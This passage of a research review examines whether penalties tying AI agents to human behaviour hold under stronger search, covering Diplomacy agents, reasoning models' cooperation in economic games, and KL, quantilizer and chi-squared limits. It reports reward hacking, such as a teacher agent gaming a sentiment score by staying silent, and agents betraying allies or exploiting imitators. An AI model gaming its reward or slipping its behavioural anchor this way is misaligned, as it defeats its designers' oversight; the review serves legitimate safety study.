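Anchored search alone doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers added it to networks trained only by imitation, it did little or no better in the population than search without a penalty, but it raised the score substantially when added to networks that had trained with the anchor. They think this training made Diplodocus's value estimates reflect how strong but human-like players would continue from a position, whereas a value function trained on ordinary games reflects the mistakes ordinary players make.

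### The tournament with people

Each of the four agents played 50 of the tournament's 200 games. The organisers paid participants by the hour so that nobody gained from colluding. They told participants that one player in each game was a bot, but not which one. They rated everyone with Elo, adjusting for the strength of the opposition and the country each player had drawn.

Among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first with a rating of 181. A human player came second at 162, Diplodocus-Low third at 152 and BRBot sixth at 119. DORA was 32nd at −20.

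Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the margins of error are large. The results don't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, and on their own they don't clearly show a difference between it and BRBot. But the 14-point difference in average score between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

BRBot's result suggests that much of the benefit may come from training with human-like partners. BRBot scored 10 points more than DORA even though it had no penalty on its own moves. Its partners never changed, so it couldn't develop private conventions with them. But DORA also lacked BRBot's human starting networks, so the partners may not explain the whole gap. Entering DNVI in the tournament would have helped separate the two explanations.

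Three expert players then reviewed seven anonymised games by each agent. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, as the most human-like and as their preferred partner. Two preferred Diplodocus-Low as a partner and one preferred Diplodocus-High. The first expert liked Diplodocus-Low because its reasons for changing alliances were easy to predict, and least wanted to work with Diplodocus-High, which seemed "very much in it for itself". But the experts' judgements varied a lot. The first called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional, and the second called it very weak.

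The experts' comments on DORA fit the idea that it had learned to play with copies of itself. The first expert said it tried to cooperate but misjudged what people would do, and didn't allow for vindictiveness. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia wouldn't attack. The third said it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it.

BRBot had a different fault. The first expert described it as "hyperactively trying to coordinate", offering support to every other player while remaining ready to attack them. Perhaps the imitator responds well to any friendly order, as Cicero's imitator did to false thanks, and BRBot learned to take advantage of that. Human-like training partners can prevent private conventions, but an agent may still learn to exploit the ways those partners differ from real people.

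Search can change behaviour more than training on rewards does. In the 2017 negotiation study, rollouts moved the system's choices much further from people's than reinforcement learning did.

### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Reasoning models raise a similar question. If one is less generous than an older model, the cause could be the reasoning it does before answering or the training that taught it to reason.

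*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four companies. In its public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or put them all into a common fund, which is doubled and shared equally. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of those points, so contributing always leaves them 50 points worse off than keeping them. In its prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives double. Each model played each game 100 times, making a single decision per game.

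| Models compared | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% and 16% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% and 3% | 100% and 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3% and 0% | 23% and 0% |

The reasoning model, listed second, cooperated less in every pair. OpenAI's o1 also enforced norms less often than GPT-4o. When one player took points from another, GPT-4o spent points to punish the taker in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. The DeepSeek pair showed no drop in that game.

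Li and Shirado also had groups of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 play the public goods game for 10 rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. GPT-4o then contributed less and less, while o1 contributed somewhat more. Groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted a public goods game with rewards and punishments and found a similar ranking. Over 15 rounds, the four non-reasoning models contributed an average of between 13.7 (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama-3.3-70B) of their 20 tokens. The top of that range is close to the human average of 18.3. The reasoning models contributed between 5.4 (o1-mini) and 12.6 (o3-mini at its highest effort setting).

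Llama gave about as much as people did, but its group didn't follow the human convention for maintaining cooperation. People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while Llama punished about once for every 17 rewards.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of deliberation. Li and Shirado assume that models released close together by the same company share their foundations. Even if that's right, the models' later training differed, and this could have changed their behaviour even when they write no reasoning.

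### Adding reasoning to the same model

Li and Shirado made a better comparison by keeping one model, GPT-4o, and changing only the number of reasoning steps it had to write before choosing. Cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% with one step to 33% with 15, and most of the drop had happened by five or six steps. The separately trained o1 cooperated 20% of the time, so written reasoning alone reproduced 63 of the 76 percentage points between the two models.

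The prompts may have affected this result, so we can't conclude that deliberation explains five sixths of o1's behaviour. In one trial that Li and Shirado describe, GPT-4o's fifth step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the instructions hadn't told it to maximise its points. Designers give a Diplomacy planner its score, but GPT-4o had to work out for itself what counted as doing well, and a list of consequences measured in points makes the points an obvious choice.

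Li and Shirado also asked GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and answer again. Cooperation fell by 57.7%. But language models often change a correct answer when someone questions it, and GPT-4o almost always cooperated at first, so any tendency to switch would have reduced cooperation. The researchers could check this by showing the model a first answer in which it had kept its points, then asking it to reflect. If it switched to contributing as often as it had switched away from it, reflection itself wouldn't be making it selfish.

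Other tests use a built-in setting to control how much a model reasons. The results differ widely.

| Model | Game | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Public goods, one round | 96% cooperate | 33% cooperate |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Public goods, one round | 99% cooperate | 93% cooperate |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 100% cooperate | 96% cooperate |
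| o3-mini | Public goods with rewards and punishments | 9.3 of 20 tokens | 12.6 of 20 tokens |

Switching on Claude's extended thinking lowered cooperation only slightly, though when Claude could share its points with a partner, it gave away 32% of them instead of 41%. By contrast, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run. At high effort, about two thirds of contributions were at least 15 tokens and nearly a third were five or fewer, so few were near the average. The players also earned less than at low effort, possibly because they punished one another more.

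Research from 2026 is also mixed. *The Memory Curse* (2026) compares the same models with and without written reasoning in repeated games. Some models stop cooperating even without written reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate without reasoning fell from 87% with no record of past rounds to 25% with a record of 80, while Llama-3.3-70B's stayed at 100% at every record length. The paper describes such collapses as unstable and variable between runs, whereas models that reasoned retaliated more systematically.

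*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models against opponents with fixed strategies, such as copying the other player's last move. Switching on thinking made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash better at games that reward thinking several steps ahead, but it hardly affected how much Gemini cooperated. DeepSeek R1 cooperated more than V3, the reverse of what Li and Shirado found. One possible reason is that players can gain from cooperating when they meet the same opponent repeatedly, but not when they play a single round.

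*Coopshift* (2026) concludes that training a model further after it has learned to predict text amplifies the loss of cooperation that comes with a longer memory of past rounds.

### Reasoning when cooperation pays

Most of the evidence suggests that reasoning models still cooperate when it is in their own interest, so reasoning does not seem to make models generally antisocial. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a "harmony game", in which a player earns more by cooperating whatever the other player does. The reasoning models cooperated in every round under every condition. Non-reasoning models often did not, because they reacted to the other player's reputation, strategy and emotions, even though none of these should have affected their choice.

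Hanabi, in which all players share one score, shows a similar difference. In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that pairs of o1 players averaged 16.4 points out of 25, compared with 6.6 for pairs of GPT-4o players. These two models differ in training as well as reasoning. None of the models tested reached even the lowest quarter of scores from 54,977 human games. Still, o1's low contributions in public goods games don't reflect a general inability to work with others.

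The same model can also go from selfish to cooperative when the incentives change. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, and all except GPT-4o almost never cooperated. When the models were told how similar their partner was to them, cooperation in six of them rose steadily from zero at 0% similarity to 100% at full similarity. A model that expects its partner to make the same choice has a selfish reason to cooperate, and higher reasoning effort brought the models' behaviour closer to that theory.

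GPT-4o is therefore a dated baseline. Much of the evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation depends on GPT-4o's unusually high cooperation, while newer models cooperate so little in this game that reasoning could hardly reduce it further.

Li and Shirado speculate that reasoning models treat situations as zero-sum because some of the techniques came from programs built to win at poker. The harmony game and Hanabi results count against that as a general explanation. A simpler explanation is that reasoning makes models respond more strongly to whatever they take to be their reward. That would fit the view that search does not inherently push behaviour toward or away from human norms.

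*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports a result that doesn't fit the simpler account. Some models withheld help from one another even though they would have lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 used bargaining words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in its private reasoning, although the task contained no market. It seems to have treated the task as competitive when it wasn't. Some other failures came from incompetence. GPT-4.1-mini almost never deliberately withheld help but still did badly, so a poor group result doesn't by itself show selfishness.

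### Do people give less when they deliberate?

People may also become less generous when they think for longer, though Li and Shirado note that this is still debated. They took their title from a 2012 paper by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, who found that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. Rand and his colleagues concluded that people cooperate by intuition and that reflection can make them selfish. But Li and Shirado also cite a later experiment in which extreme time pressure made people more self-interested.

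Decision times alone are weak evidence. Someone who always contributes may decide quickly because the choice is easy for them, so making them wait might not change their decision.

The answer affects what counts as a departure from human norms. If careful people contribute less than hurried ones, a model that contributes less after reasoning could be moving closer to careful people, much as a chess imitator with limited search moves closer to strong players. It would still fall short of an explicit norm of fair sharing. In the game with rewards and punishments, however, people gave most of their tokens even though they had many rounds to work out that they could keep them. Free riders there risked punishment, so careful thought may well have favoured contributing.

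### Experiments that would separate the two causes

In Diplomacy, researchers could start with one imitator and train three copies through self-play. One copy would train on unpenalised search, another on search anchored to the latest policy, and the third on search anchored to the original imitator. All three would play the same number of training games and have the same limits on candidate moves. They would save each copy at regular intervals and test each saved version with search off, anchored search and unpenalised search.

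With search off, any difference between a trained copy and the original imitator would be due to training. Adding search to the original imitator would show the effect of search alone. Running the trained copies with search would show whether the two effects add up or strengthen each other. Each copy would also need to play with people and, for comparison, with copies of itself. Accuracy in predicting human orders wouldn't be enough, because BRBot did fairly well with people while two of the three experts thought it cooperated poorly.

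To separate the effects of training and reasoning in language models, researchers could train two versions of the same model. One would learn to reason through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and the other would get the same amount of further training on human text. Both would then play the same games, sometimes answering immediately and sometimes reasoning first. Any difference between the versions when they answer immediately would come from the training. If either version plays differently when it reasons first, that change would come from the reasoning or from the prompt used to elicit it.

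To rule out the prompt as the cause, researchers should have the model write equally long text about something unrelated to the choice in some trials. They should include games in which cooperation lowers the player's payoff, raises it or makes no difference. They should also vary the wording, since 100 runs of one prompt show how random a model's answers are but not whether the result depends on a particular phrase.

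Researchers should have people play the same games under the same instructions, randomly assigning some to answer quickly and others to wait. The analysis would have to include everyone's answers, even those of people who missed the deadline, because dropping the slow ones would again mix up the effect of thinking with differences between people.

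## Do penalties for leaving human behaviour hold as search gets stronger?

A penalty for leaving human behaviour keeps an agent within a fixed distance of its anchor policy, however strong the search becomes. But at the settings researchers use, that distance allows serious breaches of norms that rarely apply, and a stronger search is better at finding the breaches that raise the agent's score. The anchor is also only a model of people, and errors in the score can sometimes outweigh any penalty. Several alternatives set tighter limits, but they usually reduce performance or rely on knowledge that designers may not have.

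### What piKL guarantees

Jacob and colleagues prove that, as piKL-hedge replays a turn more and more times, its average policy π comes to satisfy

KL(π‖τ) ≤ D/λ,

where D is the largest reward the agent can get. An agent that copied the anchor exactly would pay no penalty, so leaving it is worthwhile only if the extra reward covers λ·KL(π‖τ). If rewards start at zero, the extra reward can't exceed D.

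Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.1 the bound is 10 nats. An agent that always takes an act with anchor probability p diverges from the anchor by log(1/p) nats, so within this bound it could always take an act with an anchor probability of 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000. The piKL rule itself would take such an act about half the time if it were worth 1 and every other act were worth 0. At λ = 0.001 the bound is 1,000 nats, which rules out almost nothing.

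Agents in the Diplomacy experiments stayed far closer to the anchor than this bound requires. In Turkey's opening, the agent stayed close mainly because it had little to gain by deviating, as the two main options differed by only 0.01 in predicted score. At λ = 0.1, the planner's divergence from the imitator works out to about 0.001 nats, a ten-thousandth of what the bound allows.

That can change from one turn to the next. Suppose people take an action 1% of the time, and a planner with λ = 0.1 finds that it beats the alternatives.

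| Advantage of the act | How often the planner takes it |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 99.6% |

A betrayal that turns a shared draw into an outright win could easily be worth 0.5. A weak search might never find it, which would make the penalty look more effective than it is. With a better search and the same λ, the agent would betray its ally more than half the time.

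### Why averages miss rare norms

Researchers usually report an agent's average divergence from human behaviour. Suppose a norm matters on one turn in 1,000. On that turn the agent always takes an action that people take 1% of the time, and on every other turn it copies them perfectly. The divergence on that turn is log 100, or 4.6 nats, but the average over all turns is 0.0046 nats.

If humans split evenly between two options on every turn, an agent that chose one of them 55% of the time would have a slightly higher average divergence without breaking any norm. Move-matching accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, since one turn in 1,000 can change it by at most 0.1 percentage points. Reporting the largest divergence on any single turn would help, if the test games include turns where the agent might break a norm.

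### The anchor is only a guess about people

Even a tight limit on divergence from an imitator may fail if the imitator is wrong about what people would do. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell develop this objection in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Suppose a person would never tell a certain lie, but the imitator isn't certain of this and gives the lie a probability of one in 1,000. The imitator is almost perfect by the usual training measure, KL(person‖imitator), which is 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes tells the lie.

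An agent that pursues reward can make this much worse. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out everything the person would never do, so it gives such acts some probability, which the agent can exploit. Cohen and colleagues add that policies earning nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple, meaning that a short program can describe them. "Search for whatever earns the most reward and do it" is a short instruction, even if the resulting behaviour is strange. A careful imitator should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour, so it leaves the most room for the kind of policy its designers want to prevent.

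They prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer could run and gives shorter programs more weight. Any hypothesis about the person that fits the data so far has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and predicts pure reward-seeking afterwards. Both fit the past data equally well, so that data doesn't lower the twin's weight relative to the original's. If the twin's program is 20 bits longer, its weight is about a millionth of the original's, and switching to reward-seeking adds at most about 14 nats to the agent's penalty.

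The agent incurs this penalty only once. After the switch, the twin's predictions come true, so the imitator shifts weight towards the twin and assigns a high probability to further reward-seeking. An agent with a large enough lifetime budget could therefore wait for something new to happen and then abandon human behaviour permanently.

More training data barely helps, because there is nearly always a simple event still to come that the data doesn't contain. As the data grows, the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

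### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in practice, using Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. Mixtral played a student, and an agent penalised for departing from Mixtral's behaviour learned to play the teacher. The agent's reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were.

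The researchers first tried the standard penalty, which applies at a fixed rate to each token (a word or part of one), but they couldn't find a rate that worked. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty hardly mattered, or it never learned anything. They then built a policy whose total divergence from the imitation-learned policy couldn't exceed 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

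With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more silent exchanges into the conversation. It used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the plain Mixtral teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

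Lengthening the conversation with the same total divergence budget lowered the average divergence per token, but it didn't make the teacher's behaviour more normal. The agent with a 10-nat budget was silent about as often as before, and the agent with a 20-nat budget was silent more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total divergence instead of divergence per token.

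A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly fails to answer remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from that of real people than from that of the model imitating them. But Mixtral learned from many kinds of text, which may well include broken transcripts and blank templates, so some of the silence could come from that data rather than from uncertainty about teachers.

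The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern with little penalty, but not that high-reward policies are generally simple. The pattern here, silence, is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the model and the training were too weak to test the full prediction, and that the result was bad but not catastrophic.

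### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, they propose an anchor that keeps every reasonably plausible hypothesis about the person and gives each act the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns it. Suppose three hypotheses put a negotiator's chance of bluffing at 3%, 5% and 10%, and the negotiator makes an honest offer the rest of the time. The anchor then gives bluffing 3% and an honest offer 90%. The remaining 7% is the probability of asking a human for help.

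If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the anchor never gives an act more probability than the person does. Any policy within 10 nats of the anchor is then also within 10 nats of the person, so the agent can't do anything the person would never do. With a suitable cut-off for plausibility, the true description provably stays among the plausible hypotheses forever with high probability, as long as it was one of the hypotheses at the start.

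Nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently. Training several models and taking the lowest probability might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility. The agent also needs people available to answer its questions, though theory predicts it will ask less and less often.

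A cautious anchor may also prevent useful behaviour. People can recognise a cure for malaria without knowing how to find one, and the steps to finding one might include some that no person would take. An agent limited to steps a person might take would have to stop and ask someone, who might not know the answer. One could reply that a learned score can also fail in unfamiliar situations, so relying on it instead of the anchor isn't obviously safer. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation, since they aim for an agent that is somewhat better than people and doesn't cause a catastrophe, not for the best possible performance.

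### When a few scores are wildly wrong

Even with a perfect model of people, the score can be wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a score as true value plus error, and ask whether a KL penalty stops an agent from exploiting the error. The answer depends on how common extreme errors are, and in particular on whether the error distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

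Suppose human-like behaviour has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t, which is a heavy tail. An agent could add at least 10 points to its average score by raising its chance of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. It could get the same gain by aiming for much higher scores much less often. The table compares the penalty for these changes with the penalty under a light tail, where the chance of scoring above t is e⁻ᵗ.

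| Scores the agent aims for | How often it gets them | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the agent can make the penalty arbitrarily small and still keep the gain in score. If those extreme scores are all errors, true value ends up no higher than it would without optimisation. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Despite the name, the outcome needn't involve any harm. But if the errors occur on acts that break a norm, the agent breaks it rarely and for an enormous apparent reward, and the average divergence from human behaviour wouldn't reveal this.

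With light tails the picture is better. If the error is also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. Independence matters a great deal, though. In one of their examples, only mediocre answers, with true values between −1 and 1, get scores with random errors. The scores are right on average for every kind of answer, yet the highest ones go almost entirely to mediocre answers that got lucky. True value then never gets above 1, however strong the selection. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1.)

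They also examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model, then searched for strings with extreme scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. Using the best string from that search 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02 points. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search could cover very few of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

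Heavy tails are therefore probably not why today's reward models fail under search. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured more likely come from errors that depend on true value, which is the explanation Kwa and colleagues prefer. Heavy tails could matter more for agents that earn money, since financial returns are known to have them. Capping the reward would remove the tail, but a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

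### Quantilizers: a ceiling on every act

A quantilizer limits each action separately instead of limiting an average. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces the idea, which came from MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The agent ranks the actions people might take by expected score, then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often people take them. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among people, so expected harm is at most 1/q times what people would cause, or ten times when q = 0.1.

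The act with a human probability of 1 in 22,000 would have a probability of at most 1 in 2,200, whereas piKL at λ = 0.1 could take it half the time. This limit holds however high the act scores, so a badly mistaken score can do only limited damage. Best-of-n has the same kind of limit, with n in place of 1/q. Taylor proved that no other method with the same limit on harm gets a better expected score.

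The ceiling protects norms much less when people often break them. If people bluff 5% of the time and bluffs score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 bluffs half the time.

The limit also weakens quickly over a series of decisions. An agent that quantilizes separately on each of ten turns, with q = 0.1, could make a particular sequence of acts ten billion times as likely. To keep the factor at ten, it would have to rank whole plans and choose from the best tenth, and those plans might be only a little better than what people already do. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

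*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on how the score can be wrong. The guarantee holds when the score can underrate an act only by a limited amount. If the score can underrate acts without limit but overrate them only by a limited amount, either plain imitation or plain optimisation has a better guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately flawed scores: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The quantilizers learned by copying the best-scoring human demonstrations. They beat agents that simply maximised the flawed score, but only the hopping agent that copied the top 1% of demonstrations clearly beat plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only task where the guarantee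 applied. A shortage of examples may explain some of this, since the top 1% of the hopping data is about 38 demonstrations and the other datasets were smaller still.

### Penalising unfamiliar situations

Another approach is to keep the penalty but measure distance differently. The chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π‖τ) = Σ π(a)²/τ(a) − 1,

grows much faster than KL when the agent does something very rare. In the heavy-tail example, aiming for scores above 1,000 has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a χ² of about 100,000. Aiming for scores above a million lowers the KL divergence to almost nothing and raises χ² to about 100 million.

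*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a similar result for the Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). For a broad class of heavy tails, a fixed cap on such a divergence also limits how much errors can inflate the score.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also changes what the penalty compares. The usual penalty is based on what the agent does in each situation, whereas this one also takes into account how often the agent ends up in each situation. In the paper's simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin each time keeps every choice close to normal practice, but the small changes add up and the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the situations the agent reaches would detect this.

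They assume that the score has a correlation r with true value when the base policy is in control. Measuring gains in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [gain in score − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

If r is 0.8, the score rises by one standard deviation and χ² is 1, true value rises by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4 and the other numbers stay the same, the bound is negative and no longer rules out a loss. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on individual choices can give such a guarantee in general.

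Agents were trained in five environments with flawed scores and evaluated on true reward, where higher is better. The table shows the results for each penalty at its best strength.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on choices | χ² on situations and choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
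| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented disaster in all five tasks but produced almost no improvement in the pandemic and blood-sugar tasks. The χ² penalty did better in all five, though the small difference for the language model could be chance. The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a single chatbot answer, so the language-model row tests only the change from KL to χ². The best penalty strengths were also the ones that gave the most true reward, which a designer couldn't normally measure.

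To use the formula, a designer has to estimate r and train an extra network to estimate how unusual each situation is. For social norms, the description of a situation also has to include the facts those norms depend on, such as earlier promises. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same correlation assumption but uses robust optimisation to plan for the worst case.

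These methods give very different results for rare and common violations. Suppose an act is worth one point more than every alternative in a single decision. For the χ² row, the agent maximises expected reward minus 0.1·√χ².

| Method | Act that people take 5% of the time | Act that people take 1 time in 22,000 |
|---|---|---|
| piKL, λ = 0.1 | 99.9% | 50% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 50% | 0.045% |
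| χ² penalty, weight 0.1 | 100% | 0.0045% |

The χ² penalty here keeps acts that people take less than about 1% of the time at their human frequency, but lets the agent take more common acts every time. None of the three penalties would keep a negotiator from bluffing if bluffing were this rewarding and people already bluffed occasionally.

### Caution about the score, and rules for particular norms

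A planner can also lower a draft's score when that score is uncertain. Yu and colleagues do this instead of limiting how far the chosen answers move from the base model. The penalty helps when scoring errors coincide with unusual answers, as theirs often did. It doesn't help when the score for an ordinary answer is wrong but has low uncertainty, as when a reward model reliably scores flattery too highly.

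*Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) treats the imitator's probabilities as evidence of what its demonstrators valued, since actions they took often presumably served their goals. The planner adds the logarithm of the imitator's probability for each action to a reward for some extra requirement, and counts both over future steps as well as the current one. A planner that considers the imitator's probabilities only for its next move may choose a normal-looking step that leads somewhere the demonstrators would have avoided.

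In the driving simulation, the extra requirement was to keep to the rightmost lane. On a scale from 0 for the leftmost lane to 1 for the rightmost, tree search moved an imitator's average position from 0.50 to 0.99, while its success rate stayed about the same (97% against 96%). In a parking task, further training with the method raised the share of attempts that stayed off the lines from 11% to 66%. It also raised the success rate from 71% to 84%, perhaps because the lines helped guide the car into the space.

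The imitators in these tests copied trained agents, not people, and the tree search had a perfect simulator. Li and colleagues note that the method depends on the imitator being right in situations that the new policy reaches but the old one didn't, which is where Cohen and colleagues expect imitators to fail. Because the method treats the imitator's probability as one reward among others, a large enough extra reward can still outweigh it.

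Staying off the lines is an explicit norm that the designers could write down. Kramár and colleagues showed that an absolute rule can hold under search, using Diplomacy agents that had to keep their agreements. But Laidlaw and colleagues point out that constraints move the difficulty from specifying the reward to specifying the constraints. A rule against false statements wouldn't cover a misleading silence. A filter also misses some of the actions it should block, and search can still choose those.

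Combining a filter with a quantilizer would help with that last problem. Suppose 5% of people's messages are bluffs and a filter removes 99% of them. Bluffs then make up about 0.05% of the remaining messages. A planner that always sends the highest-scoring message could still bluff every time, if it found one of these bluffs and that bluff scored best. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would bluff at most about 0.5% of the time, even if the filter missed exactly the bluffs that score highest. Over many turns, the quantilizer would again have to choose among whole plans.

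### How much the record in games proves

KL penalties have worked well in practice. In chess, Go, Hanabi and Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues found penalty strengths that made agents stronger while matching human moves at least as well as imitation did. They also found that the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having a reasonable one. Even Laidlaw and colleagues' results partly support KL penalties, since an ordinary one at its best strength avoided every disaster that occurred without a penalty.

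*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also reports that moderate restraint works, based on an experiment where robots chose among 75 candidate actions using predicted safety and success. The robots chose at random with a preference for high scores, much like the piKL rule, instead of always taking the top-scoring action. This raised the rate of safe task completion by about 8 to 9 percentage points over the unsteered robot's 43.8%. Most of the gain disappeared when the preference for high scores was too weak.

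All of these successes depended on tuning. In the games, researchers could compare the agent's moves with thousands of human ones and adjust λ until the agent seemed both strong and humanlike. In an open setting, they may have no record of what people would do in the situations a strong planner creates, and no reliable measure of whether the result was good. Khalaf and colleagues note that true quality can start to fall while the score and the KL divergence both keep rising. A designer therefore can't tell when to stop from either of the two quantities that are easy to measure.

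Games also lack the conditions behind the main theoretical worries. Their rewards have a maximum, so the heavy-tail problem can't arise. Their rules never change, and the agent can't tamper with its own score. Unfamiliar positions are common in chess, and imitators handle them well, which is some evidence against expecting failure in every new situation. But a new chess position still has the same pieces and the same goal, whereas an agent working in a company might encounter a new kind of authority or a new way to get paid.

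The tests were also too narrow to show what happens as search gets stronger. Jacob and colleagues ran only small searches and measured average agreement with human moves, which would barely change even with a betrayal on one turn in 1,000. If scores run from 0 to 1, Cicero's anchor strength of 0.003 guarantees only that divergence is at most 333 nats. That limit is too loose to explain Cicero's generally good behaviour among people.

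Diplomacy with messages could provide a better test. Researchers would fix λ at the value that works best for a weak search, then give the agent more candidates and longer simulations. They would start some games just before a turn on which breaking a promise would win outright, and compare how often people and agents break it. If the agents broke more promises as their search improved while average divergence stayed nearly constant, the penalty would be failing in a way that existing measurements can't detect.
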